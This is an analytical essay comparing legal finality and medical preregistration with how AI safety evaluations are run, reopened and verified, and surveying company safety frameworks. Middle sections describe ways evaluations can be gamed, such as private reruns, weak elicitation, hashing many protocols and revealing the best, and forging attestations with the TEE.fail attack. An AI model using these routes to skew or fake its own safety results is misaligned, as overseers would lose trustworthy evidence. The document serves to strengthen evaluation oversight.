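
The Law Commission recommended the limit of one application because repeated attempts would be oppressive. A weak application could therefore waste the only chance, which is one reason for requiring the Director's consent.

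The Commission first proposed a test of whether new evidence made the whole case substantially stronger. It dropped this test because a weak case is easier to strengthen than a strong one, so the weakest prosecutions could have been the easiest to repeat. Under the Act, courts instead judge how convincing the new evidence is in itself, given the issues at the trial. By that standard, a rerun in which the developer's model solved 48 hacking tasks instead of 53 would not be compelling, but a log showing that the grader had counted failed attacks as successes might be.

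William Dunlop's case was the first to go through this process. Julie Hogg disappeared in November 1989, and in February 1990 her mother found her body behind a bath panel in Hogg's home. Police found her keys under Dunlop's floorboards, on a fob with his fingerprints. Two juries failed to agree in 1991, so prosecutors followed the usual practice of offering no more evidence, and the court recorded an acquittal. In 1999, while in prison for other offences, Dunlop told an officer that he had killed her. He pleaded guilty to perjury for lying at his trials and received a six-year sentence, but the law at that time did not allow another trial for the murder.

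Part 10 came into force in April 2005 and also covered past acquittals. In 2006, in *R v D*, Lord Phillips explained why the Court of Appeal had quashed Dunlop's acquittal. Dunlop's lawyer accepted that the confessions were new and did not dispute that they were compelling. He argued mainly that a retrial would be unfair, because Dunlop had confessed believing he was safe from another murder charge. The court was sceptical, since Dunlop had told police that he knew the law might change. It held that even if he would otherwise have kept quiet, the public would rightly be outraged if that protected him from a retrial. Dunlop pleaded guilty to the murder later that year.

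The decision seems right, but it gives other acquitted people less reason to be candid. Dunlop had told an ex-girlfriend that nothing could be done about his confession because he had already been cleared. Similarly, a developer might investigate a model that has passed less thoroughly if it expected its own findings to reopen the result.

### Why courts value finality

In its consultation, the Law Commission treated finality mainly as a way to spare acquitted people from anxiety. The responses persuaded it that it had undervalued finality in other ways:

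- People cannot plan their lives freely if the state may prosecute them again at any time.
- Officials could use the threat of another trial to harass someone they dislike.
- Families and employers also rely on an acquittal.
- A firm limit on prosecution shows that the state accepts limits on its power.

Responses still favoured an exception for new evidence, by 51 to 32. The Commission had proposed one for any crime likely to bring at least three years in prison, but it narrowed its recommendation to murder. Parliament then chose a longer list of offences.

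Finality can also encourage careful preparation, since prosecutors who expect only one trial have a reason to investigate thoroughly. The Commission at first wanted to exclude evidence that the police could have found in time with reasonable effort, much as Rule 60(b) does. Critics replied that this would punish a murder victim's family for the police's mistakes, and that few detectives would neglect a murder case just because a second trial was possible. The Commission settled on making diligence one factor for the court to weigh. A stricter rule is easier to justify in civil courts because the party that loses its chance to reopen the case is usually the one that was careless.

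Repeated hearings also cost money and make witnesses relive painful events. Paul Bator's *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963) added a more basic objection. No court can be certain that it has found the truth, so if the possibility of error justified another hearing, hearings would never end. Bator also feared that judges would take less care if they knew another court would always have the last word. He would still have allowed a new review if the first court had not given the prisoner a fair process.

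Bator's argument against repeating a hearing is strong when the kind of hearing and the evidence would be the same, but weaker when better evidence becomes available. The Commission noted that DNA testing could link a person to blood samples that had been of little use at the original trial. The second result is then likely to be more accurate than the first.

### Which errors finality protects

Criminal courts protect some verdicts more than others. In England, an acquittal becomes final as soon as the jury announces it. A conviction becomes final only when the time for an appeal runs out or the appeal courts have ruled. Even then, the convicted person can ask to appeal late or ask the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body, to send the case back to the Court of Appeal. Part 10 is a narrow exception to the finality of acquittals.

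Criminal law makes acquittals hard to reopen and convictions easier, on the principle that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In an evaluation, an acquittal corresponds to a pass and a conviction to a fail. When an AI model is tested for dangerous abilities, wrongly passing it may be worse than wrongly failing it, and the same reasoning would then make fails harder to reopen than passes.

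The direction makes a large difference. Suppose again that an unsafe system passes a test 10% of the time, a safe one passes 90% of the time, and repeated results are independent:

| Rule | Unsafe system ends with a pass | Safe system ends with a fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first result is final | 10% | 10% |
| A fail can be retested once, and a pass then replaces it | 19% | 1% |
| A pass must be retested once, and a fail then replaces it | 1% | 19% |

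Neither the second rule nor the third makes the test more accurate, but the second suits designers who mainly fear false fails, and the third suits those who mainly fear false passes.

*Burks* supports the same conclusion for another reason. It gives only one fair opportunity to the prosecution, which has to prove its case and usually has more resources than the defendant. A developer is in the same position if it has to prove that its model is safe. It controls the model, pays for the tests and can keep running them, so a limit on second chances should apply mainly to the developer. As in *Burks*, the developer could still ask for a new evaluation if the first one was faulty.

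Some of the reasons for finality don't apply to AI models. A model has no family relying on its pass, and a company doesn't suffer as a person on trial for murder does. But companies and their customers do make plans based on a pass, and a hostile regulator could harass a developer with endless re-evaluation. Part 10 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* addresses a similar danger. According to the Act's official notes, police normally need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions before they arrest, question or search an acquitted person about the old offence, and they must have new evidence or good reason to expect some. Evaluation rules could likewise require an AI assessor to give a reason for reopening a pass, such as a serious incident or a better way of eliciting the model's abilities, much as auditors withdraw opinions when they learn of facts they had missed.

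## Fixing the evaluation before the result is known

For a long time, scientists could in effect choose the main aim of a study after seeing the results. A team testing a heart drug might measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and several other outcomes, then present whichever one improved as the main aim. Even a useless drug will often seem to improve one of them by chance. Preregistration removes this freedom by requiring the team to name the main outcome and the analysis in advance.

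### Trial registries

Medicine has the largest system of this kind. The US government opened the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registering a trial before the first patient enrolls a condition of publication in its member journals. An entry lists the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the measure that will decide whether the treatment worked. Readers can check whether the researchers later changed the primary outcome. They can also see that a trial took place even if its results are never published, as happened with many antidepressant trials.

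*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, compares trials from before and after this change. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Researchers had registered only the later trials in advance.

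The comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from registration, because other things changed at the same time. By 2000, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new drug had less room to help, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out some explanations, such as a change in the share of trials that used a placebo. They also noted that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without registration, those teams could have presented that measure as the main result.

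### Registered reports

A registered trial can still go unpublished if its result is dull. Registered reports deal with this by making the journal commit itself too:

1. The researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the researchers can still change it.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds.
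4. The researchers collect the data and write up the results.
5. Reviewers check that they followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. The journal cannot reject the paper because the result is disappointing.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% figure is hard to believe because, even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need a 96% chance of detecting a true effect, and most psychology studies are too small for that.

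Again, the two groups differed in other ways. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis, and 41 of the 71 registered reports were replications, often of findings that others had questioned. But only half of the 30 that tested something new had a positive result, so replications explain little of the gap.

In an AI evaluation, the equivalent of the journal's promise would be an agreement about what happens after each possible result. The developer with the score of 53 had settled what would happen after a fail, but not when it could run the test again.

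### Broken promises and missing results

Researchers often depart from their registrations without saying so. For *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the plans made beforehand. On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and added 5.4 new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals to correct the reports of 58 trials, and the journals published only 23 of the letters.

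These changes tend to make the treatment look better. An earlier comparison by Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues, *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), found differences in 46 of 147 properly registered trials. In the 23 cases where they could judge the effect of the difference, it favoured a statistically significant result 19 times.

Some results also go unreported. US law requires many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre found in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) that 41% of 4,209 trials had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but regulators had not imposed any. Still, DeVito and colleagues could use the registry to identify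 the 1,523 trials that had reported nothing, which nobody could do for AI evaluations.

A registry is much weaker if nobody compares its entries with the published results or penalizes omissions. An AI registry would therefore need staff to make these comparisons and penalties for those who leave things out.

### What the guidance for AI evaluators asks for

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed plan for bringing preregistration to AI. The protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register after the third phase, when they have justified their methods and specified the analysis but have not collected the main data. At the end, they file a final report alongside the original plan and explain any differences.

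PREP-Eval allows evaluators to change the plan. A pilot run might show that the grading program misreads correct answers, and evaluators shouldn't have to keep using it just because they planned to. Carro and colleagues want such changes to be visible, so that readers can tell which decisions came before the results. Evaluators can register the plan publicly or share it only with a review board or another trusted body. Private registration is sensible for dangerous tasks, but it makes it harder for everyone else to notice if a plan later disappears.

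The protocol does not cover how to decide about deployment once the results are in, so following it would not make a safety test's result binding. Carro and colleagues also advise against using it when time is very short, as it often is before a product launch. A developer could avoid this problem by writing the plan while the model is still in training.

Official guidance is at an earlier stage. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, and asked for comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers tests that a computer can run and grade by itself. It describes three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from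 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also covers automated tests. It includes advice on designing the protocol, eliciting a model's abilities, tracking results and fixing faults in the evaluation.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for the reports that developers publish about their models. It was developed with advice from 23 experts, initially for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, a report should say which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. It should also give falsification conditions, meaning the findings that would have shown its overall conclusion to be wrong, and say whether the developer preregistered them.

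For example, a developer might conclude that its model cannot carry out cyberattacks on its own. To meet this requirement, it could state that it would have concluded the opposite if the model had solved 50 of the 100 tasks, or if an outside laboratory had got the model to break into a well-defended system. Such a statement is useful even after the fact, because a developer that cannot name any such result has not really tested its claim. But it is much more convincing if written beforehand, because a developer that has already seen a score of 53 can always say that only a 60 would have changed its conclusion.

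STREAM cannot prevent this, because it sets rules for reporting, not for the evaluation itself. A developer can truthfully write "not preregistered" and still satisfy the item. Other items make hidden choices easier to spot. They cover how many times the developer ran the test, how it elicited the model's abilities, how long it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation. If publishing a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body, which would confirm in the report that it had seen the detail.

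Public records suggest that preregistration is still rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines information from leaderboards, research papers and developers' reports into a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The database's field for a preregistration link was empty for all 635 benchmarks, although the score field was always filled.

Some evaluators may have preregistered their tests without the database showing it. The database draws on published material about benchmarks, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately left most planning decisions to separate registries that it may link to later. Some evaluators also keep their plans private. But readers cannot check a score in the database against an earlier plan, and they usually cannot repeat the test either. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacks at least one basic setting needed to run the test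 again, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation has reported a score, so readers seldom have a second result to compare.

### How scoring choices can reverse a safety finding

Evaluators make many decisions that seem too minor to write down, and some of these can change the conclusion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and scored 60,112 answers. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for instance by having a second copy criticise the first one's answer.

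One benchmark measured whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The preregistration said that another language model would judge these answers. An earlier version of the paper instead used a simple program that searched for typical refusal phrases. When Gringras went back to the registered method, four of five exploratory findings changed substantially:

| Exploratory finding | Phrase-searching program | Language-model judge |
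| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in needless refusals under one scaffold | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in a measure of agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Rate at which intermediate steps leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Differences between models' styles of refusing | Three distinct types | Distinct only for clear-cut requests |

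The simple program had trouble with scaffolds because they produce long passages of reasoning, which it could misclassify as partial compliance. Over 11,622 answers, its agreement with the judge was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge can also be wrong, but a second language model agreed with about 95% of a sample of its verdicts.

An evaluator who had both sets of scores could have reported either a dramatic change in DeepSeek's behaviour or a small one in the opposite direction. Preregistration settled which method should count and let readers check the paper against the registered plan, although Gringras still used the wrong method at first.

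The same study shows why a preregistered plan needs a way to correct mistakes. Gringras had registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, then realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI. Under the original plan, the study would have reported results on factual knowledge as results on sycophancy. Gringras added a proper sycophancy test in a dated addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison.

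The format of the questions also made a large difference. On the sycophancy test, models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time when choosing from listed answers and 53.3% of the time when answering the same questions in their own words. GPT-5.2 scored highest with listed answers, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led 75.0% to 60.0% when models used their own words. Either company could have put its own model first by choosing the format after seeing the results. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects both the question format and the scoring.

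When several methods are reasonable, an evaluator can also run all of them and report every result, which statisticians call a specification curve. Gringras did this for the study's main finding, that a scaffold which splits a question into parts and combines the answers lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. The effect was statistically significant in all 18 versions of the main analysis and in 233 of 256 versions in a wider set, so it did not depend on one convenient choice. But the evaluator still chooses which versions to include, so it is best to register that list too.

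### Why a timestamp is not enough

Preregistration works in medicine because the data do not exist when a drug company registers its plan, and the company cannot quickly run a five-year trial in secret beforehand. When an AI test takes only an afternoon, the developer can run it privately, adjust the prompts and tools until it likes the score, register the final version as its plan, and then present the next run as the first.

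Suppose the developer tries ten set-ups on the same 100 hacking tasks. Their true average scores have a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance adds a standard error of 2.5 points to each run. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 44 on average. If the developer registers that set-up and runs it again, it can expect a score of about 46. The official run removes the luck but keeps the weak elicitation, so the model still passes, even though everything in the registration is true.

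Outside review helps a little. Carro and colleagues point out that if reviewers can demand even small changes to a plan, researchers who run the study first risk having results that don't fit the revised plan. But the developer of an AI system could usually repeat its private search within days.

### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, restore the missing condition by using a model that nobody can query yet. Their concern is research that uses language models as measuring instruments, for example to sort thousands of survey answers. A researcher can keep rewording the instructions until the model produces the desired finding, a form of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant. Their protocol works as follows:

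1. The researcher develops the method on existing models.
2. The researcher registers the exact instructions, settings and analysis, together with rules for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered method on that model and reports the result.

The rules in the second step must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. Otherwise, the researcher could reject an inconvenient model by calling it unsuitable. The rules can include a minimum benchmark score or a maximum price.

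Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one task, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the true share should be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should be lower about half the time.

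Thomas and colleagues used 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 11 configurations that varied the wording, the randomness of the answers and the number of items per request. Some configurations were deliberately biased. One described the second day as a follow-up on which people might have chosen healthier food. Whenever a configuration produced a false finding on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released. The last row of the table covers every valid result in the study, whether or not the configuration had produced a false finding before.

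| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answer | 0% by AI | 50% lower on day two |
| Counted as a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
| Share of all results that were false findings | 12% | 24% |

The last row helps explain the others. In the food-diary task, a configuration that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% for results in general, so the researcher's search had gained almost nothing. In the peer-review task, the figures were 26% and 12%, so some of the manipulation carried over.

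The threshold for a false finding was also low, at 53%. With 100 pairs of diaries, an ordinary significance test would require 59%. Many of the 44 false findings were therefore small shifts that chance could have produced, and chance results are the easiest to eliminate. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to detect small manipulations, and they found similar protection at most other thresholds.

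They then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Across the two tasks, seven configurations had produced false findings on the previous model, and six of them failed to do so on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. Grok 4.20 could still be manipulated, since four configurations that had not worked on the previous model worked on it. A researcher free to choose a configuration after the release would have found them, so the protection came from committing in advance and not from using a newer model.

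More cunning researchers did somewhat better by registering the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often in the past. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of these attempts. It stopped at least half when the researcher accepted models from only one company, though those samples were small. The protocol did not make real effects noticeably harder to detect, and the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

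This method would need changes before anyone could use it for a safety test. A researcher who wants to classify food diaries can use any good model, but a developer needs to know about the particular model it plans to release. The developer also builds the next model itself, so it could train that model to do well on a published test. An assessor could adapt the method by fixing the protocol before the developer finishes training and keeping the tasks secret until the model is final. The assessor would later have to prove that it had not changed them.

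### Publishing a hash of the protocol

Cryptographers can commit to a secret document with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. Its designers intended it to be practically impossible to find two files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash.

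An assessor could use it like this:

1. Put the tasks, grading rules, model settings, pass mark and rules for repeating the test into one file.
2. Add a long random number, so that nobody can discover the contents by guessing likely versions and hashing each one.
3. Compute the hash and publish it somewhere that records the time and that the assessor cannot alter.
4. Carry out the evaluation.
5. Reveal the file and the random number to the public, or to a trusted reviewer if the tasks are dangerous. The reviewer recomputes the hash and checks that it matches.

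A match proves that this exact file existed by the recorded time, but not that the assessor followed the plan or that nobody had already run the test.

A published hash also cannot prove that there was only one plan. A developer could publish the hashes of twenty protocols, run them all and reveal only the one with the best result. An unsafe model with an independent 10% chance of passing each protocol would pass at least one of the twenty 88% of the time. The same trick works against next-model preregistration. If someone secretly registers five configurations, each with an independent 27% chance of carrying over, there is a 79% chance that at least one will.

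Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that existing registries take some precautions. AsPredicted, a site for registering studies, blocks entries that are nearly identical to earlier ones, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a set period. The first precaution doesn't work for hashes, because two almost identical plans have unrelated hashes. A registry that accepts hashes must therefore count them and require the owner to reveal the plan behind every one by a deadline.

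### Proving a score without revealing the model

A hash says nothing about whether the reported score is correct. Usually the public has to trust the developer, which will not hand over its model for others to test. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For an evaluation, the process looks roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The assessor publishes a hash of the tasks.
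2. Software translates the whole evaluation into a very long list of equations that link the weights and tasks to the final score.
3. The developer runs the evaluation and produces a short proof that the secret weights and tasks match the published hashes and satisfy all the equations.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or the tasks.

A valid proof shows that the score follows from those weights, tasks and grading rules, so the developer cannot invent a score or secretly use a different model. Tobin South and colleagues demonstrated this kind of evaluation in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024).

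The developer should publish the hash of its weights before it receives the tasks, because whoever produces the proof needs both the weights and the tasks. Someone else should choose the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words. Otherwise, the developer could try many sets of random numbers and prove only the run with the best score.

The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the computing they require. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. A hacking test with 100 tasks and 1,000 such passes per task would take almost three years at that speed on one machine, and the most advanced models are far larger. Newer methods may be faster, but an agent also uses browsers, files and other programs, and the proof would have to cover those too. For now, zero-knowledge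 proofs suit short question-and-answer tests better than long agent tasks.

### Running the test on attested hardware

Secure hardware offers a cheaper guarantee. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can also attest to what it ran:

1. The developer loads the encrypted model into the sealed area, and the assessor loads the encrypted tasks.
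2. The processor computes a hash of the evaluation program before starting it.
3. The program runs the test and calculates the score.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash and the score, using a secret key that only a genuine chip should have.
5. Outsiders check the signature with the chip maker's public records, and compare the hash with that of the program they expected.

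In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in this way. The method lets the developer keep its weights hidden from the assessor and the assessor keep its tasks hidden from the developer. The computation runs at close to normal speed, so the method could handle much larger tests than zero-knowledge proofs can.

However, the guarantee depends on the chip maker and on the machine's physical security. The TEE.fail attack, described in 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD server processors. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker forge attestations. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has when it tests its model in its own data centre, so someone else should have custody of the machine.

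Neither a proof nor an attestation shows that the test was good. If the registered set-up gives the model too few tools, both will certify a misleadingly low score. They also don't show that customers will get the model that passed, unless someone checks the hash of the deployed version. A developer can also collect ten genuine certificates and publish only one.

### Counting the attempts

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
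| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-stamped hash | This exact plan existed by a certain time | Whether anyone followed it, and how many other plans existed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This score follows from these weights, tasks and rules | How many other runs took place |
| Attested hardware | A genuine chip ran this program and got this score | How many other runs took place, and whether anyone tampered with the chip |
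| Registry that counts attempts | How many official runs someone started, and which have no result | Runs outside the registry |

A registry can close most of the gap by authorizing each run. The developer first files the hash of its final model and set-up under its legal name, and the assessor files the hash of the test. The registry then issues a random number valid for one run. That number determines both which of several hidden task sets the model gets and the model's own random choices. The secure machine includes the number in the signed result. If no result arrives by the deadline, the registry lists the run as missing, and readers can assume the worst unless the developer has a documented explanation, such as a power failure.

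The developer whose model solved 53 tasks could still ask for a second run, but everyone with access to the registry would know it was the second. It could also practise privately as much as it liked, but this would not help it pick a lucky set of tasks, because it would not know which tasks were coming. The developer could still deliberately choose a weak set-up, so the assessor should control the elicitation or at least approve it before the run.

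No technical method can force a developer to use the registry. Medical researchers began registering their trials in large numbers only when leading journals refused to publish unregistered ones. For AI, whoever relies on the results, such as a regulator, a large customer or an insurer, would have to refuse unregistered ones, whether good or bad.

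## What AI safety frameworks and laws do with a bad result

No regulator yet rejects unregistered AI evaluations, so the consequences of a bad result depend mostly on the developer's own safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three all promise extra protections for models with dangerous abilities, but none treats a single test score as decisive or limits how many times it may run a test.

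### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model at each company solved 53 of the 100 hacking tasks. At OpenAI, staff would report the score, along with other evidence, to the Safety Advisory Group. The group could conclude that the model had reached the "High" or "Critical" level, that it had reached neither, or that it needed deeper tests. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

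Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on its early-warning tests so that staff notice when a model is approaching a "critical capability level". A score at the alert threshold leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, an internal governance body must accept a written argument for its safety before general release.

The score might not count towards any threshold in Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for models that could sabotage important work, and one for automating research, especially AI research. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote it to comply with California law.

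| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 |
| What triggers action | A judgement that a model has crossed a threshold | A judgement that a model is High or Critical | A score at an alert threshold |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
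| Testing again first | No limit | No limit, and the group may ask for deeper tests | No limit, and an alert leads to further assessment |
| When a new evaluation is due | For a Risk Report every three to six months, and for a significantly more capable model | For a new frontier model, an unexpected jump in ability or a major change in use | Regularly, and after an exceptional rise in ability |
| Who can amend the framework | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company | The company |

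Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified tests in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a requirement to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons not to rely on one score, but the change removed the clearest way for an outsider to tell that a model had failed.

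In the same update, Anthropic admitted some lapses, which it lists on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations was three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or counting the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

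### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have treated a model as dangerous before they were sure it was. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, when early tests could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed the assessment was preliminary and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that OpenAI paused Astra's training for just over two weeks.

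More tests then confirmed the Critical rating, the first that OpenAI had given any model. The company still released Astra in September, but with stronger safeguards and at first only to a limited group.

More tests have also reversed a warning at Anthropic. In February 2025, members of the safety team told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. He delayed the launch despite strong commercial pressure, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg. After almost a week of further tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

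Because of the delay, nobody outside the company was exposed to the model while its danger was in doubt. Infobae does not report how many tests the team ran, or whether the team had decided beforehand which results would clear the model. Without those details, readers cannot judge whether the second conclusion deserved more trust than the first.

Three months later, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make such weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections, called ASL-3. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, required the company to reassess a model that moved up to ASL-3 and check whether it needed even stronger safeguards. This re-evaluation could lead to stricter protections but could not remove the ASL-3 ones.

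Google took a similar precaution in August 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google added safeguards while it continued to assess whether the model had reached the critical level.

### Changes close to a release

A developer can also change the consequence of a failed evaluation by amending its framework. Anthropic did so on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that needed its ASL-3 security standard. The amendment made the standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection of a model's weights against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal them. Anthropic's explanation, which may be right, was that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal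 the weights.

Anthropic had already dropped another promise, made in 2023, to define the next level (ASL-4) by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include the warning signs that its tests would look for. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without those warning-sign tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that later versions had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also said that its current policy defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4. It had recorded the change in its published documents, though not prominently.

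OpenAI made a larger change in April 2025. It had previously promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. The new version of its Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI release models rated High if it judges the safeguards sufficient. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as clearer guidance with stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. But a critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, which makes it hard to tell when OpenAI has broken its commitment.

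The new version also dropped persuasion as a category because, OpenAI said, the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the old Critical level had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Once a company drops a category, no test result in it can trigger the framework's protections.

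OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). It promised to announce any such change and to confirm first that the risks had really shifted. OpenAI has also been rewriting its requirements. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (August 2026) reported that the rewrite began after Astra approached the Critical threshold.

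### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to stop training if a model became too dangerous for the company's safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

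Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models past the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that competitors create anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve.

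GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that admitting to constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance but thought it had broken promises that people had relied on. These views are compatible, because a framework that its author can rewrite is a weak promise, and it is better for outsiders to know this before a model crosses a threshold than afterwards.

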